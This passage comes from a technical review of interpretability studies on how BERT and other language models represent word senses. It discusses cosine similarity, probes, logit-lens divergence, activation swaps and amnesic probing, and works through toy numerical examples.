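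Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, corrected for the cone in a study of 21 models. They used sentences for two unrelated meanings of each word, ten per meaning, and measured similarity in degrees:

angular similarity = 90° − the angle between the two states

They corrected each similarity by subtracting the similarity of random words in the same sentences. Their final score is the corrected similarity between uses with the same meaning minus the corrected similarity between uses with different meanings. The correction removes the effect of the cone and should also remove some of the effect of topic, because if sentences about river banks share a topic, the random words in them should reflect that too.

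For English, the score peaked at 18.5 degrees in the seventh of the smaller BERT's 12 layers, and at 20.8 degrees in the fifteenth of the larger BERT's 24. These scores are better evidence than uncorrected similarities that BERT separates unrelated meanings. RoBERTa-base, about the same size as the smaller BERT, reached only 11.4 degrees. Llama 3.1 8B, a far larger model, reached 16.9 degrees, but it reads from left to right and so had no access to words after the homonym.

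Half of the homonyms in the study also differed in part of speech between meanings, such as "fly", which can be a noun (the insect) or a verb. Their scores were almost always higher than those of homonyms with a single part of speech. (The paper's conclusion has this reversed, but the results are clear.) So part of the apparent distance between meanings may be a distance between nouns and verbs. Nair and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing noun senses only with other noun senses, and verb senses only with other verb senses.

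A few dimensions with very large values can also dominate cosine similarity, as in the toy case where two sentences about different senses had a similarity of 0.98. Even without such extremes, cosine similarity depends on many numbers that have nothing to do with the sense. As an alternative, Nair and colleagues trained classifiers to identify senses and recorded which senses the classifiers confused. For words with enough data, the confusions correlated with human judgements at 0.65, compared with 0.52 for the distances. The classifiers could give more weight to the numbers that mattered for a particular word, but they also had the advantage of training on labels.

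A word's position also affects its hidden states, because the starting vector includes position. Nair and colleagues note that Mickus and colleagues (2020), in *What do you mean, BERT?*, found that the hidden states of the same word vary with position. SemCor sentences differ in length and put the word in different places, so some of the distance between its states may come from position rather than meaning. This effect is more likely to hide a difference in sense than to appear to create one, unless the senses tend to occur in different positions.

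Haber and Poesio reduced the effect by making the ambiguous word the subject of short sentences, and Rivière and colleagues did so by changing as little as possible between sentences. Even so, in the Spanish results, the distances matched human ratings better when the sentence ended with a full stop, and larger models did better than smaller ones only when it was there. People's judgements about "aceite" presumably don't depend on a full stop, so the distances must reflect something besides the word's sense.

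### Grouping uses without labels

If a word's hidden states differed mainly by sense, an algorithm should be able to recover the senses by grouping those states. Mosolova and colleagues tested this on words from SemCor in their natural proportions, alongside the test of BERT's substitutes. The table compares grouping by the larger BERT's hidden states with putting all uses of a word in one group. The scores are B-cubed, which is higher when each group contains only one sense and all uses of a sense are in the same group.

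| Method | Verbs | Adjectives | Nouns | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of BERT's hidden states | 65.8 | 75.7 | 72.3 | 71.1 |
| One group per word | 65.7 | 80.0 | 75.2 | 73.6 |

The rule did better overall, and the hidden states matched it only on verbs, which have the most senses. Mosolova and colleagues then added up to 150 sentences per word from Wikibooks, a collection of free textbooks, to give the algorithm more uses to compare. On a separate set of test words, the improved method scored 74.0 and the rule 74.4. Only methods that used Wiktionary, a free online dictionary, beat the rule, and the best of them scored 76.0. That method used Wiktionary's examples to fine-tune BERT and to show the algorithm which uses belong together, and it took the number of groups from Wiktionary's list of senses.

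These scores are compatible with the finding that averages based on three labelled sentences per sense work well, because the labelled sentences show which differences between hidden states matter, whereas a grouping algorithm has to treat all differences alike. If "bank" appears in news reports and novels, the algorithm may separate the two kinds of text instead of the word's senses. Choosing the number of groups is another problem. Mosolova and colleagues used the silhouette score, which is undefined for a single group, so their method may have split words that have only one sense.

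The result therefore counts only against the strong claim that sense is the most prominent difference between a word's hidden states.

### Starting vectors as a store of meanings

All of these studies measure hidden states that already include information from the sentence. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) instead study the starting vectors, which are the same in every sentence, and ask whether these vectors work like a mental dictionary, with an entry on the meaning of each word.

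The question comes from a debate in philosophy. Some philosophers argue that words have no standing meanings, and that speakers work out what a word means each time from how people use it and from the situation. François Recanati called this view "meaning eliminativism". In a separate paper, Jumbly Grindrod had already described how a language model could work this way. Its starting vectors would be placeholders that identify which word is present, and any information about meaning would come from the later layers.

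Grindrod and Grindrod took the learned vectors for all 50,265 tokens in RoBERTa-base and sorted them into 200 groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts each vector in the group with the nearest average. They set aside 74 groups that mostly contained symbols, word parts or only a few tokens. They read through the other 126 and found 67 whose members clearly had related meanings, such as clothing, body parts, family relations and military terms. They conclude that RoBERTa has a kind of word store, which rules out some versions of meaning eliminativism for models like it.

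The evidence against pure placeholders is strong, because there would be no reason for "knee" and "thigh" to have similar placeholders. The count of 67 is less certain. The researchers named the groups after seeing what was in them, and a few of the names, such as "Comparative adjectives", describe grammar as much as meaning. Spelling also affects the groups, as there are two for colours and flavours, one with "Blue" and "Chocolate" and the other with "purple" and "chocolate".

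A sceptic such as Titus could accept the whole result, because a model can learn to place "knee" near "thigh" from the words that occur around them. The groups show that the information is in the hidden states, which is enough to reject the placeholder view, but not whether it amounts to meaning in Titus's stronger sense.

For word senses, the main limitation is that both senses of "bank" share one entry, and k-means must put that entry in a single group even if it is related to both money and water. At most, the entry can combine information about both senses, and later layers would have to select the relevant part.

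Rivière and colleagues suggest that this could explain why different senses stay too close together in the Spanish models. If the starting vector mixes the senses, traces of the wrong one may survive in later layers. An experiment could test this by replacing "bank" with "shore" in sentences about rivers and checking whether the states of "bank" are closer than those of "shore" to the states of words like "loan".

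### From distance to use

Researchers calculate the cosine similarity between the states of "bank" in two sentences, but BERT processes each sentence separately and doesn't make that comparison. Its predictions depend on how later layers respond to the state of "bank" in the sentence being processed. As with the output weights in the toy case, an attention head's weights can cancel a large difference between two states or amplify one that hardly affects their cosine similarity. The grouping of starting vectors by meaning is more likely to have some effect, because all of them pass through the first layer, where similar vectors give similar queries, keys and values.

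Agreement with human ratings doesn't solve this problem. It makes it less likely that the pattern of distances is an accident, but people's ratings are not part of BERT's computation. Rivière and colleagues call their analyses "essentially correlational" and recommend experiments that change or remove parts of the model.

The match could also come from the contexts. Related senses tend to occur in similar contexts, and the states of almost any word placed in those contexts might show the same pattern. Researchers could check by replacing "newspaper" with "hotel" in Haber and Poesio's sentences. If the distances between the states of "hotel" matched the ratings for "newspaper" equally well, the original match would be weak evidence about how BERT represents the word "newspaper".

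The choice of layer also matters. Nair and colleagues and Haber and Poesio summed the states from the last four layers. In the final layer, the state of "bank" can no longer affect what BERT predicts for a gap elsewhere in the sentence. Garí Soler and Apidianaki also found that self-similarity rises again near the final layer, which they attribute to BERT recovering the identity of the input word for its prediction. That word is "bank" in both a river sentence and a loan sentence, so its states may become more alike even if BERT has used the difference in sense. Distances between late-layer states can therefore be a poor guide to what BERT predicts.

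The middle layers are a better place to look for evidence that a model uses the differences between senses. The smaller BERT separated English homonyms most clearly at layer 7, and BETO separated same-sense from different-sense pairs best at layer 6. In both models, at least five later layers could pass the difference on to the hidden states of other words.

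## Evidence from measuring inside and output in the same model

Most studies of BERT measure either its outputs or its hidden states, so comparing the two usually means combining results from different sentences and versions of the model. A few researchers have measured both in one model, and the two measurements often disagree. A model may give good answers even when the distances between its hidden states look uninformative, or poor answers even when a probe can extract the right information from those states. Whether such a disagreement is evidence about the model depends on how the researchers measured its outputs and hidden states.

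### Relations between concepts in BERT

Gawin (2025), in *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent*, asked whether BERT represents the type of relation between two concepts. The study's reasoning would apply equally well to word senses, which it didn't examine. Gawin took 3,600 pairs of concepts from ConceptNet, a large database of everyday knowledge, divided equally into three categories. Taxonomic pairs concern kinds ("dog" and "animal"), mereological pairs concern parts ("wheel" and "car"), and functional pairs concern uses and effects ("stove" and "cooking").

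BERT received each pair of concepts with a separating marker between them. Gawin took the hidden state of the marker that BERT adds at the start of every sequence, and used it to measure what the study calls performance and competence. Performance was the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the states of 70 per cent of the pairs and tested on the rest. Competence was the extent to which pairs with the same type of relation had similar states. Gawin measured this by computing the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between every two states, then correlating these distances with an ideal pattern, which is 0 for two pairs with the same type of relation and 1 for two pairs with different types.

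Gawin then fine-tuned BERT to sort pairs into the three categories and measured both again, this time using the classifier trained along with BERT.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy ("performance") | 79% | 90% |
| Correlation with the ideal pattern ("competence") | 0.04 | 0.77 |

A classifier trained on shuffled labels was about 33 per cent accurate, the same as guessing. The correlation of 0.77 is close to the maximum of about 0.82 that perfect grouping would reach with three equal categories. Gawin concludes that BERT performs well before fine-tuning by relying on associations rather than competence, and that it organises its knowledge by relation only after training on labelled examples.

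The 79 per cent doesn't measure BERT's behaviour, because the classifier is a probe and doesn't use BERT's own output distribution. So before fine-tuning, the study compares two ways of reading the same hidden states. To measure behaviour, Gawin could have given BERT gaps to fill, such as "A wheel is part of a ___".

The step from "no clusters" to "no competence" is also doubtful. In the earlier toy case, four sentences with "bank" could have the states (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), where the first number depends on whether there is a water word and the second on the sense. A linear probe would identify every sense correctly. But two states with the same sense are always 1.98 apart, while states with different senses are 0.02 or 2 apart, equally often. The same-sense distances are exactly in the middle of the ranking, so Gawin's correlation would be 0. By this definition, the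 model would have no competence even if all its outputs depended on the sense.

The low correlation therefore shows only that the type of relation is not a major difference between the start marker's states. The classifier's success on new pairs shows that pairs with the same type of relation share something that a weighted sum of the numbers can detect. This shared feature may be superficial. The classifier did best on functional pairs, whose second item is often an activity, such as "cooking", so it may have relied partly on parts of speech. Shuffling the labels can't rule this out, because that breaks the labels' link to parts of speech as well as to relations.

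The categories are also debatable. Each combines three ConceptNet labels, and the taxonomic one includes both "is a" and "distinct from", which are nearly opposites. If BERT had instead grouped pairs tightly by the nine separate labels, that alone would have produced a correlation of about 0.27, so such a grouping can't explain a figure as low as 0.04.

The choice of hidden state may matter more. In its original training, BERT used the start marker's last state to predict whether the second passage followed the first, which doesn't require sorting relations into types. Fine-tuning then trained the same state to predict Gawin's three categories, so the states predictably formed three groups. The rise to 0.77 shows that the training worked, but BERT could already have represented relations before it, for instance in the states of the concept words.

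In Haber and Poesio's study, BERT's cosine similarities matched human ratings of word meaning fairly well without fine-tuning, so the result does not carry over to word senses either.

### Good ratings and uninformative distances

Newer models gave a very different result on Haber and Poesio's sentences. In *Lost in Disambiguation* (2024), Capone, Auriemma and colleagues used 236 of the sentence pairs to test versions of Mistral, Gemma and Llama with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions. They asked each model to rate from 1 to 100 how similarly the two sentences used a word, and measured the cosine similarity between the word's hidden states in the two sentences. The table shows the correlations, with cosine similarities taken from the last layer.

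| Model | Model's ratings and human ratings | Cosine similarities and human ratings | Model's ratings and cosine similarities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.40 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| Gemma | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Llama | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The models' ratings agreed moderately well with people's, but the cosine similarities were almost unrelated to either set of ratings. Averaging the last four layers didn't help. Eighteen of the pairs had no human ratings, so the researchers assigned them values near 0 for unrelated meanings and near 1 for identical ones. Without these pairs, the models' ratings correlated somewhat less with people's, at 0.33, 0.42 and 0.58.

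Capone and colleagues suggest that individual hidden states represent related senses poorly. But a model computes its ratings from its hidden states, so whatever made the ratings agree with people's must have been somewhere in those states, even though comparing two of them by cosine similarity didn't reveal it. The narrow cone doesn't explain this well in Mistral and Llama, where random words had average similarities of only about 0.14 and 0.23 in the last layer. It remains a possible explanation in Gemma, where the average was 0.75.

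A more likely explanation is where the hidden states came from. These models process text from left to right, so when they reach "newspaper" in "The newspaper fired its editor in chief", they haven't yet processed the words that show its sense. Capone and colleagues therefore had each model copy out both sentences before rating them, and measured the word's hidden states in the copies. By then the model had processed both sentences, so each state could contain information about both uses. Also, a state near the last layer mainly serves to predict the next word of the copy, so two uses of "newspaper" with the same sense could have quite different states if "fired" follows one and "hired" the other.

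The models also gave the rating several steps later, after writing a short reason. They had to write the reason first because they tended to repeat the same number for every pair when they gave the rating first. They could therefore work out the similarity while writing the reason, using much more than the two states the researchers compared.

### Poor answers and accurate probes

Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *Trick or Neat*, found the opposite gap. They asked four models with about 7 billion parameters whether sentences were ambiguous, wording the question eight ways. One set of 224 sentences consisted of 16 with an ambiguous word, such as "Yesterday I went to the bank", and altered versions of those 16. Average accuracy on this set ranged from 27 per cent for Gemma to 49 per cent for Qwen.

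These scores partly reflect a tendency to answer "yes". Gemma scored exactly 26.7 per cent with six of the eight wordings, which suggests that it answered "yes" to nearly everything and that only about 27 per cent of the sentences counted as ambiguous. If so, always answering "no" would have scored about 73 per cent, more than any of the models did. A model with this bias may still distinguish the two kinds of sentence. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for ambiguous sentences and 0.80 for the others, it will answer "yes" every time, but its probabilities will separate the two kinds perfectly.

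Karamolegkou and colleagues also trained linear probes on hidden states from Llama and Gemma. From layer 5 on, a probe of the sentence's last noun classified the sentence as ambiguous or unambiguous with at least 90 per cent accuracy. From layer 12 on, a probe of the question's final token scored 85 to 90 per cent. This second result is more striking because the model uses that token's state to begin its answer. They conclude that the models have information about ambiguity but fail to use it effectively in their outputs.

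The probes didn't test word senses, however. The researchers ran them only on 142 versions of "The man saw the woman with the telescope", in which either the man or the woman may have the telescope. The dataset counts this sentence as ambiguous but not "The man saw the woman with the dress", because people don't use dresses to see. The grammar allows both readings of the second sentence too, so a model could reasonably call it ambiguous. The probes could learn the dataset's convention from labelled examples, whereas the models had to answer without any. The probes may also have detected whether the last noun names something people look through, rather than whether the sentence has two readings.

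The gaps in these two studies run in opposite directions and call for different conclusions. When a model's answers are good but its hidden states seem not to contain the relevant distinction, the first thing to doubt is the measure of the states, because the answers must be computed from those states. When the answers are poor but a probe succeeds, the information is available but didn't determine the answer. The model may not use the information, the question may have been a bad way to elicit it, or the probe may have learned something slightly different from its labels.

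Method probably explains much of the contrast. Capone and colleagues used cosine similarity, which gives weight to every large difference between two states, while Karamolegkou and colleagues trained probes to find the relevant difference. Gawin used both methods on the same BERT states, and again the probe did well and the cosine similarities did badly.

### Predictions that diverge while hidden states converge

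In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) tried to explain the gap that Capone and colleagues had found. They studied three models that process text from left to right: GPT-2 Small with 12 layers, Llama 3.2 3B with 28 and Qwen 2.5 32B with 64. Each pair of test sentences used one word in two senses. Some of the words were homonyms, like "bank", and others had gained a newer, related sense, like "mouse" for the computer device.

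For each pair and layer, the researchers measured the cosine distance between the word's two hidden states. They also applied the model's final output step to each state, as if that layer were the last. This technique, called the logit lens, gives a probability for every possible next word. To compare the resulting distributions P and Q, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

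which is 0 if the distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The table gives the results for homonyms in the early, middle and late layers. Some divergences in Llama and Qwen were infinite, so their figures are ranks from 0 to 1.

| Model | Distance: early | Middle | Late | Divergence: early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2.08 | 10.70 | 16.45 |
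| Llama | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Qwen | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

In all three models, the hidden states were furthest apart in the middle layers and then became more alike, while the predictions kept diverging. Words with a newer, related sense showed the same pattern. The states were closer in the late layers than in the middle ones, but no closer than in the early ones, so Scott and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that predictions differed most where the states differed least.

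The researchers did not correct for the similarity of random words. But they point out that Ma and colleagues, who made this correction, also found that the separation of homonyms fell in the late layers of Llama and Qwen models. The fall is therefore probably real.

In a further experiment, Scott and colleagues swapped hidden states between sentences. The steps were:

1. Run the model on both sentences, for example "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money".
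2. Take the state of "bank" at one layer in the first sentence and put it in the place of the state of "bank" in the second.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Count how many of the ten most probable next words are the same as in the first sentence.

| Model | Swap in early layers | Swap in middle layers | Swap in late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34% | 77–79% | 96–97% |
| Llama | 28–34% | 73–78% | 95–96% |
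| Qwen | 23–24% | 66–69% | 95% |

The ranges cover swaps in both directions. Scott and colleagues interpret the late-layer results as causal evidence that the states still carry the difference in meaning and determine the output, even though the states have become more alike.

They also set the states of one layer at a time to zero and measured how much of the difference between the two uses disappeared from later layers. In Llama, this removed at most about 14 per cent of the distance between the states, on average, but at least 95 per cent of the divergence in predictions. GPT-2 and Qwen lost nearly all of the difference when an early layer was zeroed and much less when a late one was. Zeroing a layer destroys all kinds of information, so this experiment can't show which layers deal specifically with word senses.

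### How much the swaps show

In a left-to-right model, the final-layer hidden state of "bank" alone determines the prediction for the next word. Replacing it with the state from another sentence must produce that sentence's prediction, whether the two sentences differ in the sense of "bank", in topic or in grammar. A swap one or two layers earlier has nearly the same effect, because the remaining layers can do little to change the prediction. The figures of 95 per cent and above are therefore almost guaranteed, and they would probably be just as high for a word with one sense, such as "hotel", in two different sentences.

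The middle layers are more informative, because later layers could have used the other words in the sentence to restore the original prediction, and mostly they didn't. But the swapped state carries everything the model has gathered by that point, including traces of "steep" or "local", so this result doesn't isolate the sense of "bank" either. In the early layers, the swap may have had no effect. The researchers had required the two sentences to share fewer than 40 per cent of their most probable next words, so the overlap of 23 to 34 per cent measured after the swap could have been there before it.

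Selection also affects the main finding, because Scott and colleagues kept only pairs whose final predictions diverged by more than 0.5 for the layer measurements and more than 1 for the swaps. This excluded few pairs from the layer measurements, where 156 to 167 of the 190 candidate pairs of homonyms remained. The selection can't explain why the states became more alike, but because of it the study can't show how often a model's predictions distinguish the senses of a word.

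It is also unclear which state the researchers measured. They illustrate the swaps with "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". A left-to-right model has processed the same words when it reaches "bank" in both sentences, so its states for "bank" must be identical at every layer. The distance and the divergence must then both be 0, and a swap can't change anything.

That pair doesn't appear in the published list of sentences for the swaps, which has the steep bank and the local bank instead. But the list for the layer measurements includes "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", and marks the pair as used with all three models. According to the study, the hidden states were taken "at the target word position". But the predictions at "pen" would have been identical in both sentences, so the pair would have failed the selection test. Either the test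 used predictions from a later position, such as the end of the sentence, or the pair must have been included by mistake. If the measurements also came from a later position, they don't compare two states of the same word.

Even when sentences begin differently, the words before "bank" may not reveal its sense. In "The bank of the river was muddy", another sentence from the list, only "The" comes before "bank", so the state of "bank" can't reflect the river sense. Any distance between that state and the state of "bank" in "I need to go to the bank to deposit money" must come from the different openings.

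Scott and colleagues included a control for word order. In Llama's middle layers, the states of "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat" were much closer to each other than the states of homonyms were, with a typical distance of 0.22 against 0.55. But the control sentences contain the same words, whereas the homonym sentences mostly contain different ones. A better control would put an unambiguous word in two contexts that differ as much as the homonyms' contexts do.

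### Similar states with opposite predictions

Simple arithmetic can produce the central pattern, so it needs no special explanation. If a model's last hidden states for "bank" are (10, 1) in a sentence about a lender and (10, −1) in a sentence about a river, their cosine similarity is 0.98.

Suppose also that the model can predict only "money" or "river" as the next word, with the output weights (0, 3) for "money" and (0, −3) for "river". Multiplying the first state by these weights gives scores of 3 and −3, so

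P(money) = e³ / (e³ + e⁻³) ≈ 0.9975

For the second state the scores are reversed, and "river" gets 99.75 per cent. The two states are almost the same by cosine similarity but give opposite predictions, because the large number they share has no effect once the output weights are applied.

Adding a middle layer with the states (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) reproduces the change across layers as well.

| Layer | States | Cosine distance | P(money) in the two sentences | Divergence |
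|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) | 0.12 | 95.3% and 4.7% | 2.7 |
| Late | (10, 1) and (10, −1) | 0.02 | 99.75% and 0.25% | 6.0 |

From the middle layer to the late one, the difference in the second number doubles, so the predictions move further apart. But the shared first number grows fivefold, so the cosine distance falls, even though the information about the sense has only become stronger. Real models have thousands of numbers per state, and the example doesn't prove that they work this way, but it shows that a fall in cosine distance is no evidence that a model is losing a distinction.

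### What carries over to BERT

BERT's output step uses the same arithmetic, so two gaps could have last hidden states with a cosine similarity of 0.98 and still get opposite predictions.

The experiments don't transfer to BERT so easily, and Scott and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings hold for models like it. BERT is easier to study in one respect, because it reads the words on both sides. Its states for "pen" can therefore differ between "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". Such pairs suit BERT well because only the word that settles the sense changes, but they can't be used to measure a left-to-right model at "pen", since it hasn't read that word yet.

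GPT-2 also differs from BERT in that it uses the last state of "bank" to predict the next word, whereas in BERT that state affects only the prediction for "bank" itself. If BERT's states for "bank" become more alike near the last layer, the predictions made from them should also become more alike, which is the reverse of what Scott and colleagues found.

Researchers could run a comparable test on BERT by placing a gap after the word, as in "The steep bank is ___" and "The local bank is ___", and swapping the state of "bank" between the two sentences at each layer in turn. A swap after the last layer could not affect the gap, whereas in a left-to-right model it fully determines the next word. A clear effect in BERT's middle layers would therefore be stronger evidence than the 95 per cent figures are for the other models. A weak effect would be harder to interpret, because BERT can also fill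 the gap by using "steep" or "local" directly.

Researchers could also compare BERT's states and outputs sentence by sentence, as Capone and colleagues did with their models. Coenen and colleagues found that joining two sentences could move a word's state towards the wrong sense, so researchers could check whether BERT also fills a nearby gap with words that fit the wrong sense in the same cases. The states would preferably come from a middle layer. If the errors coincided, this would link the states to the outputs more closely than separate averages can. But a misleading word such as "river" near "bank" could cause both errors independently, so the match would not prove that the output depends on the state of "bank".

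## Evidence from changing the hidden states

Scott and colleagues swapped a word's entire hidden state between two sentences. A more selective intervention changes only the information about the word's sense. If this changes BERT's prediction for a nearby gap from "profitable" to "muddy", BERT was using that information.

In the toy case, no probe could distinguish the model that used the sense from the one that ignored it, but changing the number for the sense could. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a small network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output.

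Unlike in the toy case, where we know which number to change, researchers studying BERT have to find the information among 768 numbers. Most of the problems with this kind of evidence come from that search.

### Removing a property from BERT's states

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed information from the hidden states of BERT-base and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. They studied six properties, none of which was word sense: a word's syntactic role (such as subject or object), its part of speech in a fine and a coarse classification, the type of name it belongs to (such as a person or a place), and whether it starts or ends a phrase. For each property, the steps were:

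1. Collect BERT's last hidden states for words with known labels.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the labels. Its weights pick out directions in the space of hidden states.
3. Remove those directions from every state.
4. Train a new probe on the changed states, remove its directions too, and repeat until a probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
5. Pass the changed states to BERT's output step and count how often it still predicts the right word.

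Removing one direction w from a state h means subtracting the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w

In the toy case, removing the direction (0, 1) turns (1, 1) into (1, 0).

Removing hundreds of directions could damage almost any prediction, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions. They count a property as used only if removing its directions does more damage than removing the random ones. The table shows the results for predicting masked words. Before any removal, BERT got 57 to 58 per cent of them right.

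| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Words right after random removal (%) | Words right after targeted removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role | 820 | 71.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, fine | 675 | 78.3 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 240 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Type of name | 95 | 90.7 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of phrase | 35 | 85.5 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of phrase | 52 | 83.2 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

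The result for syntactic role is uninformative because a hidden state in BERT-base has only 768 numbers, so removing 820 random directions leaves nothing. For parts of speech and names, targeted removal did clearly more damage than random removal. For phrase boundaries, targeted removal made almost no difference, although the probes detected them far more accurately than guessing, which would be right 59 per cent of the time.

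When Elazar and colleagues also ran the experiment with the words visible to BERT, they found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy on a property and the damage from removing the property (p = 0.871). This is weak evidence against a general relationship, because with only six properties a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because one clear case is enough to show that a probe can succeed on information that BERT's output step does not use.

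Elazar and colleagues point out that BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Changing only the last layer would be even less informative for word senses, because the last state of a visible "bank" affects only the prediction of "bank" itself. A useful test of word senses would have to change an earlier layer.

As a further check, Elazar and colleagues added the correct labels back as extra numbers and retrained the output step. For fine-grained parts of speech, accuracy at predicting masked words rose from 6.0 to 59.5 per cent, slightly above its level before the removal. They take such a recovery as evidence that losing the property caused the drop in accuracy. But knowing a masked word's part of speech helps to predict it anyway, so a recovery doesn't show that the removal left everything else intact.

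### Gentler removal

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties and added two methods that remove far fewer directions. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average state of all other words to the average state of the words with that label. LEACE also uses the labels to choose its directions, and has been proven to remove everything a linear probe could use. The table gives the percentage of visible words that BERT still predicted correctly, which was 94.1 before any removal.

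| Method | Syntactic role | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Same number of random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| Same number of random directions | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| Same number of random directions | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

With the original method, removing random directions did more damage than removing targeted ones for two of the three properties. That method had to remove 779 and 765 directions to erase these properties, which is nearly the whole hidden state. The gentler methods needed to remove only 41 and 45, and removing that many random directions had almost no effect. The damage from targeted removal with these methods must therefore come from losing the property itself or something closely tied to it.

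The conclusion that BERT uses these properties still holds, but the effect is much smaller with other removal methods. Removing syntactic role lowered accuracy by 87 percentage points in the original study, but by 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. A statement about how much BERT depends on a property therefore means little unless we know the removal method.

Overall accuracy can also obscure which words are affected. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used mean projection to remove information about coarse parts of speech, accuracy fell by 68 points for determiners (words like "the"), 5 points for nouns, and not at all for verbs. Removing information about word senses might affect only the few gaps where the sense matters, which an average over all words could easily miss.

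### Correcting a state instead of erasing it

Erasing information can show that BERT uses it, but not whether a state represents the wrong sense. Harding therefore defines three interventions, called ablate, modify and correct. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers get information from a state, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the ways they might do it. For a state h, let g(h) be the probabilities a probe assigns to the senses of "bank", and let h′ be the state after an intervention.

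- To ablate the sense, the change must make every suitable probe less certain: H(g(h′)) > H(g(h)).
- To modify the sense, it must move every suitable probe closer to a chosen answer q: D(q‖g(h′)) < D(q‖g(h)), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
- To correct the sense, it must do the same with the true sense as q.

Each intervention must also leave the outputs of probes for other properties almost unchanged. No one can check every property, so Harding suggests testing those that could plausibly explain the model's behaviour and comparing the intervention's side effects with those of random changes of the same size.

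By this standard, the repeated-probe method has two weaknesses. It removes only the information that linear probes can detect, so a small neural network can sometimes still recover the property. It also changes the states more than the definition requires. Ablation only has to make the probes' predictions less certain, but this method makes them completely uncertain, which increases the risk of damaging other information. Harding's alternative is to adjust a state in small steps that change a probe's prediction about one property, with a penalty for changing predictions about others.

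A test for misrepresentation should start with sentences that BERT gets wrong. If BERT preferred "muddy" to "profitable" after "The bank by the river raised its fees", researchers would first check that probes classify the hidden state of "bank" as meaning a riverbank. They would then change that state until several separately trained probes classify it as meaning a financial bank, while probes for grammatical number and for whether the sentence contains a water-related word give the same results as before. If BERT then prefers "profitable", the original state misrepresented the meaning of "bank".

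In the toy case, correcting the sense number could separate two sources of error. Suppose the sense number for this sentence is 0.5 when it should be −1. With u = 0 and v = 2, correcting it lowers P(muddy) from 0.73 to 0.12, so the wrong sense number caused the error. With u = 2 and v = 0, P(muddy) is 0.88 before and after the correction, because the model relies on the water word instead.

In BERT, a correction that has no effect would be harder to interpret, since later layers might bring back the wrong sense from "river". A large change could also produce a state unlike any that BERT normally computes, with unpredictable effects. Swapping in a state from another sentence avoids this second problem, but Harding points out that the swap is a correction only if the new state represents its own sentence correctly, which is part of what the experiment is supposed to test.

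### Swaps in a fine-tuned BERT

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) combined output tests, probes and swaps in the same BERT model to examine how it handles general and specific words. The study introduced MoNLI, a dataset of 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one noun. The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. If children are holding flowers, they are holding plants, but holding plants does not imply holding flowers. Negation reverses this, so "The three children are not holding plants" implies that they are not holding flowers.

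BERT can't answer such questions without fine-tuning, so the researchers first trained it on a general dataset of sentence pairs. It then correctly answered 94.4 per cent of the MoNLI pairs without "not", but only 2.2 per cent of those with "not". It apparently compared the nouns and ignored the negation. After further training on some of the negated pairs, it scored 90.0 per cent on other negated pairs with different nouns.

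A simple procedure solves the whole dataset by working out which of the two nouns is more general, then reversing the answer if the sentence contains "not". To find out whether BERT did something similar, the researchers looked for a hidden state that carried the relation between the nouns. They considered 36 states, those of both nouns and the start marker at each of the twelve layers. Linear probes could read the relation accurately from all but two of these, so they did little to show which states mattered.

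The swaps were more selective. If a state carries the relation and BERT uses that relation, replacing the state with one from another pair should reverse BERT's answer when the two pairs have opposite relations, and leave the answer unchanged otherwise. The researchers tried swaps at all 36 places, chose the second sentence's noun at the third layer, and ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every combination of two examples.

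They then searched for groups of examples in which every swap had the predicted result. The four largest had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If swaps affected the output at random, the expected number of groups with more than 20 examples would be less than one hundred-millionth.

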